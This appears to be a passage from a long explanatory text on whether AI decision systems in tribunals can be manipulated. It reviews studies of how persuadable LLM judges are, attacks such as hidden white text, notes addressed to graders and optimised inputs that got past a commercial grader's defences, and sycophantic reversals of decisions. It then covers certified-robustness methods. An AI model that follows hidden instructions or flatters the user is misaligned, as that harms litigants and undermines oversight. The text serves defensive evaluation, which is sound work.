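Hidden text is easy to condemn because no party has a good reason to address the court's software in secret. Open argument is harder to classify. A hearing would be pointless if nothing a party said could affect the result, yet a court should not simply side with whoever hired the better writer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, set out to measure where language models fall between these extremes. This is the full account of the experiment that Suttle described in *Judge Dread?*

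Each of the 15 appeals had at least one dissenting judge. Five came from the United States Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Each judge model received a summary of the facts and the central legal question.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. For every appeal, each model wrote ten arguments per side of at most 300 words, five from the facts alone and five after receiving a summary of the arguments in the real case. The total was 1,200 arguments. In each trial, the researchers drew one argument per side, always from different advocates, put the two in random order and asked the judge model to name the winner.

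Their measure of persuadability starts with a single pair of advocates. If the two win m₁ and m₂ times in n trials, then

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p₂ = |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Adding p₂ to one half gives the more successful advocate's win rate. The researchers also averaged p₂ over all six pairs of advocates.

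This average ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the 20 judge set-ups, which makes the top win rate 70% rather than the 71% in the paper's text. For the most unequal pair of advocates, the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. Some of this is noise, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. A judge model that answered at random would score about 0.04 with 100 trials per pair, roughly the number of trials used here. All the reported effects were still statistically significant.

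A model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will also seem hard to persuade, so a low score is not necessarily a good sign. Suttle and Lillis ran further experiments to tell these two explanations for a low score apart. In one, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In another, they asked each judge model to decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had ruled against. The table shows six of the 20 set-ups. For the middle and last columns of results, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had withdrawn by then.

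| Judge model and setting | Average persuadability, advocates given facts only | Result changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 0.185 | 24% | 74% |
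| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.195 | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column of figures and one of the worst in the others. It chose the first party about half the time, so it had no steady preference for either position. But reversing the order still changed most of its results, which looks much more like guessing than judgment. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their decisions far less often when given a one-sided argument, which suggests they had formed a view of the case.

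The order of the parties should never matter, so the reversal test is the clearest evidence of a legal defect. Across the 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed 11% to 58% of results. The paper compares this with how consistently each model answered when given no arguments, and concludes that order changed more results than the models' ordinary inconsistency would explain. The comparison is convincing only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree in about 6% of cases (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), while reversing the order changed 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so repeated runs could disagree in up to about 15% of cases, more than the 11% that changed on reversal. Running the same arguments twice in the same order would have shown how much of the change was due to order.

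In the one-sided trials, how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision depended on how the operator set up the conversation. It did so in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency, acquired in training, to agree with the user. A tribunal that let a losing party respond to a draft ruling would create much the same situation. Cases like the one in Parauapebas, where only one side appears, also resemble the one-sided trials more than the main experiment.

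### Whether good law or good writing persuaded the models

Persuadability would be less worrying if the stronger advocates won by finding better legal points, and there is some evidence that they did. The researchers made each of two advocates argue against itself, with only one side shown the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, but the effects were small and only one was significant on its own. Persuadability was also usually higher for American cases than for Irish ones. The models probably handle American law better, so this difference fits the idea that they were responding to legal content.

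Other results suggest that the judge models may respond to features that have little to do with the law. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for assessing the models' judgments.

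Some models' decisions also correlated with the number of arguments each side made. One version of Qwen3-8B sided with the advocate who made more points in 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model a tribunal used could pad or trim a submission accordingly, and the other side might never notice. However, the researchers did not add or remove points while keeping the rest the same, so these patterns may partly reflect some other difference in the quality of the arguments.

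The missing comparison with human judges matters here because skilled advocacy affects them too. Suttle and Lillis say the comparison should use senior lawyers and judges, which would be expensive, rather than the paid survey respondents common in studies of persuasion. Even with that comparison, they consider how much influence is too much to be a political question about how a legal system treats people who argue badly.

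The experiment used short summaries, 300-word arguments and mostly models from 2025. An assessor should therefore repeat it with the tribunal's own model and documents rather than rely on its percentages. The design would be easy to reuse because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

### A definition that covers both kinds of failure

A system that ignored everything would resist manipulation perfectly. The property to demand has to include responding to things that matter. With f(x) again standing for the system's outcome on case file x, it has two parts:

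- Stability: if a changed file x′ differs from x only in legally irrelevant ways, then f(x′) = f(x).
- Responsiveness: if the change is one that alters the right outcome, then f(x′) changes to match it.

The second condition includes the phrase "alters the right outcome" because a relevant fact need not be decisive. Suppose the invented tribunal must set aside a repayment demand if the agency caused the overpayment and the appellant could not reasonably have noticed it. New evidence that the agency made a mistake is relevant, but if the appellant plainly knew about the mistake, she still loses, and a system that ruled for her because of that evidence would be wrong.

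A system that upheld every demand would pass the stability test but fail the responsiveness test, and one that chose at random would fail both. The tribunal can test responsiveness only on clear cases, because someone has to know the right outcome. It can test stability even on appeals that divide the judges, because reversing the order of the parties should make no difference, no matter who should have won. But stability alone cannot show that an outcome is right, because a system can give the same wrong answer to every version of a file.

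If a language model does not always give the same answer, the tribunal should compare the probabilities of each outcome instead of single outcomes. Suppose a model sets aside a demand in 52 of 100 runs on the original statement, and in 49 of 100 after a change of font. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the number fell to 20 after the change, the font would be affecting the result, even though the model sometimes upheld the demand before. A 52 to 48 split on the original statement is also a problem, because the appellant's result depends on which run the tribunal happened to use.

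The size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal importance. Changing "I received the letter" to "I never received the letter" adds one word and may decide the appeal. Rewriting a rambling statement in short, clear sentences may change hundreds of words without changing anything legally relevant. Hidden text should be ignored for a different reason. Its words could be relevant if a party stated them openly, but while they are hidden the other side has no chance to answer them.

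### Why neither set of changes has a complete list

No one could list all the irrelevant changes. Even a full list of harmless word substitutes would leave out white text, metadata and the order of the attachments. People also invent new methods of manipulation. Connecticut's rule on AI in filings was only weeks old when Elliott filed his motion, and Spader wrote that its drafters had "hardly imagined" what Elliott did.

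Relevant changes are hard to list for a different reason. Whether a change is relevant depends on the law and on the rest of the file. A stay in hospital may excuse an appellant who failed to report a change in her income, but only if she was there when the report was due. The same sentence about a hospital stay could therefore decide one appeal and be irrelevant in another. If Parliament later removed the excuse, it would be irrelevant in both. Lawyers also win cases by persuading a court that a fact everyone had ignored is important. Anyone writing a complete list would have to settle those arguments before lawyers had made them.

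Experts will also disagree about some of the entries. For example, they might disagree about whether swapping "forgot" for "overlooked" is harmless. A lawyer who thinks it is would consider a changed outcome a failure, while one who doesn't might consider it correct.

The tribunal can still work with partial lists. Suppose three of its judges independently mark whether the difference between the statements in each of 500 pairs should affect the outcome, and they agree on 430. The tribunal can use those pairs as test material. The other 70 show where it has not yet decided what its law requires. The judges would need to review the labels whenever the law changed and add pairs whenever someone found a new way to manipulate the AI.

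## What testing by attack can show

A court can learn how often manipulation would succeed by having a tester attempt it before litigants do. The tester takes cases with an agreed right outcome, changes them in ways that should not matter, and counts how often the system's decision changes. Most published tests attack models that predict judgments or language models that grade other models' answers, so a court must work out how far the results apply to its own system.

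### The procedure in order

The tester first defines the threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do, because testing against an appellant with one attempt is little evidence that a system can resist an adviser with thousands. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, defined one for RobustJudge, their software for attacking language models used as graders. Their attacker can put anything in the answer it submits, but can't alter the grader's instructions, tamper with files in transit or see a competing answer. Encryption and digital signatures don't stop this attacker, because the manipulative text is in the attacker's own submission. An appellant is in a similar position but can normally see the other side's papers, so a court should test against someone who can tailor a filing to them.

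The next step is to collect test cases with known right outcomes. Li and colleagues collected about 2,100 tasks in translation, summarising, programming, logic, mathematics and professional knowledge, each with a good reference answer. They had a weak language model write a poor answer to each task and checked by hand that it was poor. A sound grader prefers the reference answer, so an attack succeeds if the grader picks the poor one. The invented tribunal could use appeals that three of its judges independently agree should fail. That would leave out close cases, where an attack is probably most likely to change the outcome, so the results may make the system look more robust than it is.

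The tester then attacks the grader. RobustJudge has 15 methods for this. Eight make a fixed change to the answer without feedback from the grader. The other seven search for text that fools the grader, using either its responses or another model as a stand-in.

The tester must also adapt the attack to the defence. If the tribunal installs a filter for hidden text, someone who knows how the filter works should try to get hidden text past it. Without such an adaptive attack, the tribunal learns only that its filter stops the tricks its designers thought of. Keeping the filter secret does not replace this test, because advisers who file hundreds of statements will notice what gets through.

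Last, the tester reports how often the attack changed the outcome. The usual measure, the attack success rate, includes only cases that the system decided correctly before the attack. If the tribunal's system rejects 480 of 500 bad appeals and hidden text makes it grant 12 of those 480, the rate is 12/480, or 2.5%. A change in the model's estimated probability from 0.10 to 0.40 would not count, because the appellant still loses, but it is worth reporting separately because it suggests that a stronger attack might work.

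### Early attacks on models that predict judgments

The early legal experiments used models far smaller than today's. Raj and Devi tested each of their models on 1,000 case descriptions in which they had replaced the words that most influenced the model with near-synonyms. The most robust model fell from 81% to 39% accuracy in predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found any violation, and from 75% to 37% on petitions to the Supreme Court of India. Both results are worse than chance, which is possible because the attack searches for changes that make the model wrong.

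Raj and Devi then trained the model further on altered examples, which is called adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack rose to 69% on the European cases and 58% on the Indian ones. Accuracy on unaltered cases changed little, rising slightly on the European cases and falling by about three points on the Indian ones. However, it is unclear from the paper whether they built fresh attacks against the retrained model. If they reused the old ones, the 69% figure overstates the model's accuracy against an attacker who adapts. They also relied on software to check that each altered text was similar enough to the original, so some of the synonyms may have changed the legal meaning.

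Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, were more careful about meaning. They consulted legal experts on which edits should leave a judgment unchanged, such as masking a comma or deleting a paragraph number. They then tested these edits on Legal-BERT, a model trained on legal documents. On European human-rights cases, each type of edit changed well under 1% of the model's predictions. They call the share of unchanged predictions a "certified ratio", but it is an ordinary test result, not a mathematical proof.

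The paper's text says that irrelevant changes would eventually alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, which is much more worrying. The paper doesn't reconcile this figure with the results for individual edits. Perhaps the small figure is the risk per edit and the large one is the risk per case. If each edit had an independent 0.2% chance of changing the prediction, 78 edits would be enough to reach 14.4%. These case descriptions average about 1,600 words, so the word "the" alone could provide that many places to make an edit.

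A similar difference probably explains much of the gap between the two papers. Chen and colleagues applied edits of a fixed type, while Raj and Devi searched for edits that worked. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, losing a single bracket changed Legal-BERT's prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. Random typing errors would rarely remove that bracket, but a search could find it.

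### Attacks on language models used as graders

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, screened 863 works and selected 45 for a detailed review of the security of language-model graders. Preprints qualified only if an author had more than 5,000 citations, so 45 understates the amount of research. Earlier surveys of these graders, some covering hundreds of papers, mostly mentioned attacks briefly or not at all. The field is still young, and courts have no established standard for these tests yet.

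RobustJudge is among the broadest experiments so far. Li and colleagues report that many of their attacks succeeded often across tasks and models, and that the most effective combined several simple techniques. JudgeLM-13B, a model built for grading, was the safest by average attack success rate, while GPT-4o was the safest by how much attacks inflated its scores. Models designed to reason at length had no consistent advantage. The wording of the operator's instructions also made a large difference to robustness, so the tribunal would need to test its system as configured and repeat the tests whenever it rewrote those instructions.

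None of the eight defences was best on every measure. Splitting the text into different fragments before the grader processed it reduced successful attacks most, but made the grader much worse at ordinary grading. Having a language model check each answer for manipulation first was a better compromise, although it added a model call per answer.

The experiment also shows why the tester has to adapt. Li and colleagues attacked a commercial grader that Alibaba runs on its cloud service. Their standard attacks had little effect, so a tester who stopped there would have approved the grader. But when they used a search to optimise the inputs and made them longer, they got past its defences and substantially inflated its scores.

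Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, used files more like the motion in Connecticut. They hid white text in PDFs of trivial sums and gave the PDFs to six models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o answered correctly without the hidden text, but when the text was present it gave the wrong answer that the text named. Four short problem sheets are too few to give a useful failure rate, but the sums were so easy that difficulty is unlikely to explain the error.

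### Results for models in use in late 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Subramanian added one of three fixed texts to the worse answer and instructed every model to ignore claims about grading. The table gives results for one of these texts, a note addressed to the grader. Three of the systems are decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, much like the tribunal's classifier. The accuracy figures come from a larger set of questions with no attack.

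| Model | Type | Accuracy without attack | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Language model | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Language model | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Language model | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small language model | 65.6% | 77.3% |
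| DReX-Max | Decision model | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 79.7% | 49.0% |

Accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide were only four points apart on accuracy, but the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and half of Mercury-Decide's. Haiku was less accurate than Mercury-Decide but far harder to mislead. Robustness also depended on how the operator asked the question. A different piece of text reversed 5.1% of DReX-Max's correct verdicts when the model chose between two answers, but 21.7% when it assessed each answer against a checklist.

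These rates can complete the earlier estimate of harm at the invented tribunal. Suppose 400 appellants a year who should lose hide text in their statements, and the system would reject all their appeals without the hidden text. About two would win at Opus 5.5's rate, 196 at Mercury-Decide's and 309 at Qwen's. The tribunal would have to measure the rates on its own appeals, because Subramanian's questions were not legal disputes.

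The low rates also reflect a weak attack. Subramanian used the same text against every model and didn't revise it when it failed. His results are good evidence that today's strongest models resist a crude trick someone might copy from a website, but they don't show how well those models would resist a specialist with time to experiment.

Haiku's accuracy rose under attack, from 74.6% to 88.1%. Subramanian suggests that the models treated the note as evidence against the answer containing it. That helped in this experiment because he always attached the note to the worse answer. At the tribunal, an appellant with a good case might unknowingly paste in such text from a template, and a model that treats it this way could rule against her because of it. A fair test would put the text in statements that should win as well as in ones that should lose.

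Changes that contained no instruction altered verdicts more often. Subramanian also used a published collection of bias tests, which rewrite an answer while keeping its substance. Giving the better answer an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of the language models' verdicts. Even Opus 5.5, which almost never followed the note, changed more than half of its verdicts. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts. Two models checked whether the rewrites kept the original substance. Excluding rewrites that failed made little difference to the results, except for one type of citation, where nearly all failed.

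Some of the effect of tone may be reasonable, because the graders had to consider helpfulness and an angry answer can be less helpful. That doesn't justify the effect in a tribunal, where people who have received a demand for money often write angrily or fearfully, and their tone isn't a legal reason to make them repay. The tribunal would need separate tests for tone and citations even if its system had passed every test for hidden instructions.

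### Identical questions, different answers

Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical input. Subramanian sent 50 questions twice to each of five decision models and got the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. He did not repeat the questions to the language models, so ordinary variation may account for some of their reversals, which ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%.

Legal questions can produce much more variation. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of the United States Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a language model to summarise the facts and each side's best arguments in five paragraphs and change the names. They then asked each of three models every question 20 times, at the setting that should make a model choose its most likely continuation every time. A model counted as unstable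 on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which doesn't allow that setting, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. Possible causes include small differences in how servers round and add numbers, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not determine the cause because the companies keep the details private.

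The models are from 2024 and the cases are unusually hard, so the percentages may be much lower for a current model handling routine appeals. But 20 runs miss some instability. If a model gives its rarer answer 2% of the time, 20 runs have a 67% chance of missing it.

If a system's outcomes vary between runs of the same case, some attacks will appear to succeed by chance. Suppose a system gives the right outcome in 14 out of 20 runs. If the tester runs the original once, gets the right outcome, and then runs an altered version once, there is a 30% chance of a wrong outcome even if the alteration had no effect. The tester would then wrongly blame the attack.

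Rerunning the unaltered case as a control shows how often the outcome changes without an attack. Suppose the tribunal reruns 500 unaltered appeals and 20 outcomes change, then adds hidden text to them and 30 change. The extra ten could easily be due to chance. If 200 outcomes changed in 5,000 unaltered appeals and 300 changed with the hidden text, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

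### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the tester draws appeals and harmless changes at random, runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. The true failure rate might still not be zero. If it is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 tests would produce no failures less than one time in 20, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. At the invented tribunal, that rate would mean up to 40 wrong outcomes among 40,000 appeals a year. To show a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, or four appeals a year, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, or 63 appeals a year.

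The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. A tester could reach 3,000 by making ten versions of each of 300 appeals, but the ten versions of an appeal may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests amount to only 300, and the bound rises to 1%, or 400 appeals a year. The assessor should therefore ask how many different appeals the tester used, as well as how many times the tester ran the model.

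Labelling test appeals can cost more than computing. If three judges each spend 20 minutes deciding the right outcome of each appeal, 3,000 appeals take 3,000 hours of their time. Labelling 30,000 appeals would be almost 19 years' work for one judge, at 1,600 hours a year. Stability tests take less of the judges' time, because they can approve a general change, such as a different font, once for thousands of appeals.

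### Why the bound fails when a litigant chooses the input

All of this applies to inputs drawn at random, but a litigant who wants to win chooses inputs deliberately. In the earlier example of rehearsal, a failure rate of 0.1% per version gave a litigant with 1,000 attempts a 63% chance of success, and 3,000 tests without a failure do not rule out that rate.

A lower failure rate doesn't help much against a more persistent litigant. Suppose only 0.03% of versions flip the outcome. The system has a 41% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but a litigant with 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of beating it. To keep a litigant with 1,000 attempts below a 5% chance, the tribunal would need a failure rate of about 0.005% per version. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 58,000 random tests without a failure, or more than half a million if the litigant had 10,000 attempts.

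Real versions of a case are not independent, which can make the danger smaller or larger. Suppose nine appeals in ten are immune to rewording, and 1% of versions change the decision in the tenth. The average rate of changed decisions is still 0.1%, but only 10% of litigants with 1,000 attempts would succeed, and those with vulnerable appeals would be almost certain to. Random tests that use one version of each appeal can't distinguish this from every appeal being slightly vulnerable. Real attackers can also keep a change that raises the score and build on it instead of guessing at random, as the search methods in RobustJudge do.

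A more useful test allows the attacker a fixed number of attempts at each appeal. The tester could take 300 appeals that should fail, allow 1,000 attempts at each, and report how many the attacker eventually wins. This takes up to 300,000 runs of the model, but judges need to read only the versions that win. If the attacker wins none, the tribunal can say with 95% confidence that the same method, with 1,000 attempts per appeal, would win no more than about 1% of such appeals.

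Testing by attack covers only the methods that the testers try. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if an attack fails, someone more skilled might still succeed. The tribunal could reduce that doubt by hiring several independent teams, giving them full details of its defences and paying for each new weakness they find. It still couldn't quantify the risk from methods nobody has tried. A robustness certificate avoids this problem for a stated set of changes, because it covers every change in the set.

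### Mistakes in scoring the attacks

A tester can easily check whether an output is "uphold" or "set aside". Checking whether each of thousands of reworded statements keeps its legal meaning, or whether the system's written reasons make sense, is harder, and the tester would be tempted to give that work to another language model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reasons for caution. It covers attacks that try to get harmful answers out of language models, where an automated grader decides whether an attack has worked. The paper's authors and contractors labelled 6,642 answers that one grader had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them, or 22%, although the paper prints that percentage beside the wrong group.

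The graders' errors also changed which attack appeared most successful. One method generates up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that seems most harmful, so it has many chances to find an answer that the grader wrongly marks as harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. On some kinds of request, nearly all the graders gave the same wrong grade, so agreement between them did not guarantee that a grade was correct.

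The sample was unusually difficult because it contained only answers that a grader had already flagged, and judging harmfulness differs from judging legal meaning. But a tester looking for rewordings that win appeals would face the same selection problem. Among thousands of candidates, a version that subtly changes the facts is more likely to change the outcome, and an automated check may wrongly accept it as preserving the original meaning.

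Suppose the tester reports 200 successful rewordings, and lawyers who read a random 50 find that 20 of them changed the facts. The other 60% of the sample are genuine, so the best estimate is 120 genuine successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the same kind of correction. This correction removes false alarms but can't recover successful attacks that the checker rejected, so lawyers have to sample the rejected versions too. If the checker rejected 10,000 outcome-changing versions and lawyers found no mistakes in a random 300, there could still be about 100 genuine attacks among the 10,000.

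## How a mathematical proof of robustness works

A robustness certificate is a proof about one input. Somebody first defines a set of permitted changes, such as replacing up to five words, and the certificate states that none of them alters the system's outcome for that input. If C(x) contains every version of statement x that the permitted changes can produce, then

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in C(x).

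The certificate holds no matter how skilled the attacker is or how many attempts they make, even if C(x) contains all 2^1000 rewordings of a 1,000-word statement.

A certificate doesn't show that the outcome is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the outcome is both right and certified. If the invented tribunal's system decides 97 of 100 appeals correctly and has certificates for 60 of those 97, its certified accuracy is 60%. The other 37 correct decisions may or may not be vulnerable.

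The tribunal sees only the statement that an appellant files, which may already contain a manipulation. A certificate for the filed version can still show that the manipulation did not change the outcome. Suppose an adviser replaced five words of an honest draft, and the certificate proves that replacing any five words of the filed version would not change the outcome. Restoring the original five words is one such replacement, so the honest draft would have produced the same outcome.

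### Bounding the score instead of trying every version

The toy word-counting model is simple enough to certify by hand. Its score is a sum, so the lowest score any combination of substitutes can produce is the sum of the lowest weights available at each position. The highest score is the sum of the highest weights. For a 1,000-word statement with one substitute per word, this takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 2^1000 runs of the model.

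The appellant who was in hospital and "forgot" to report a change scored −0.2, and replacing "forgot" with "overlooked" raised her score to 0.6. That range includes zero, so she can't have a certificate. This is the correct result, because the swap does change her outcome. Another appellant mentions the hospital twice and says she forgot. Her score is 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0, and "overlooked" would raise it to 1.8. Both scores are above zero, so the swap cannot affect her result.

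Neural networks are harder to prove robust because their outputs aren't simple sums. Many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose the permitted changes can move a quantity v inside the network anywhere between −1 and 1. Two units compute a = ReLU(v) and b = ReLU(−v), and the final score is s = 1.5 − a − b.

The crudest method computes the range of each value in the network separately. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts s between −0.5 and 1.5. Because that range includes zero, the method can't give a certificate. But at least one of a and b is zero whatever v is, so the true range of s is 0.5 to 1.5 and the outcome never changes. The estimate is too wide because the method treats a and b as independent, although both depend on v.

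A better method bounds each unit with a straight line. When v is between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + v)/2 and b is at most (1 − v)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, v cancels, giving a + b ≤ 1. So s is at least 0.5, and this bound is a certificate.

Other verifiers use a shape called a zonotope to track how quantities are connected. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a central point by moving along fixed directions, each by an independent amount between −1 and 1. Two quantities can share a direction, so if v lies between −1 and 1 and a network adds v to −v, the movements cancel and the result is exactly zero. Tracking the two ranges separately would give anything from −2 to 2.

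A verifier can also split the problem into cases. If v is positive, b is zero and s lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If v is negative, a is zero and s has the same range. In both cases s is above zero, so the proof is complete.

Splitting every uncertain unit eventually gives an exact answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative methods, which either certify that none exists or give no answer. When a conservative method gives no answer, the system may be vulnerable, or the bounds may be too loose, as they were with separate ranges for a and b.

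### Why an exact answer can take too long

Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 experimental networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. In the worst case, each network has 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

A cleverer method might avoid checking most of the cases, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once, but every known method that is guaranteed to find one or rule one out takes time that, in the worst cases, grows extremely fast with the size of the network.

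Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 100 statements, each true or false, and a long list of rules about how they combine. An engineer can turn it into a ReLU network that gives a particular output only if some set of answers satisfies all the rules. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether that output is possible could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have tried and failed to do for decades.

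Typical cases take less work than the worst case because Katz and colleagues' algorithm splits a ReLU only when it has to, and many ReLUs never need splitting. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best recent measure of progress is an annual competition in which every tool gets the same questions and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first tried these questions, some took days and others never finished. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line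 bounds with case splitting.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winner proved all 18 properties of it. This doesn't show that a language model of similar size could be verified, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 properties allowed changes to only one pixel, which leaves no uncertainty about most of the network's units.

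Transformers, the design behind language models, were much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60% of images correctly. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each, after the designers had removed the easier ones that a basic method could prove. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but that score needs confirmation. The designers had also removed most questions with counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other questions for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

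One of the competition's tasks did involve language. A larger model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorted those numbers into two classes. The sentences came from medical queries and from questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers generated reworded versions of each sentence, drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contained them all, and asked the verifiers to prove that the network put every point in the box in the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases within the 20-second limit for each. They proved the claim in 418 cases (39%) and found counterexamples in the other 662.

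A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, so the 39% may understate how well the classifier handles real rewordings. The proofs also cover only the small network. If the tribunal used this design, it would have no proof about the larger model that turns words into numbers, which a strange wording would affect first.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. On the sentence task, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, 86 times. The winner made one error elsewhere, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. An assessor should ask for results from at least two independently written verifiers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers. The difference is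 small but can matter when a score is very close to the boundary.

### How much accuracy a certificate costs

A network trained only for accuracy tends to have loose bounds. In certified training, engineers include the bounds in the training objective so that a verifier can prove more about the network. Kaulen used a recent form of this training for the competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The permitted change is how much an attacker may alter each colour value in the image, on a scale of 0 to 255.

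| Images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
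| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Kaulen describes these classifiers as the state of the art. A change of 2 in 255 is invisible to most people, yet the best network can be certified on only two thirds of the images. Training for a change of 8 in 255 lowers accuracy even on unaltered images to 57%, while networks trained without certification in mind classify well over 90% of them correctly.

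Images that α,β-CROWN can't decide also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For a change of 2, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, 60.3% against 66.0%. But if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN reached no answer for 2,994 of 60,000 images, which took almost 35 days of computing at 1,000 seconds each.

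### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works without analysing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each, and takes the most common answer as the decision. The certificate applies to this vote, so an operator who wants the protection must also use the vote for real decisions.

Cohen and colleagues worked with images and drew the noise for each colour value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, where colour values run from 0 to 1. Their certification procedure has four steps:

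1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many give that answer.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the true share of copies that would give that answer. They used 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change smaller than the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

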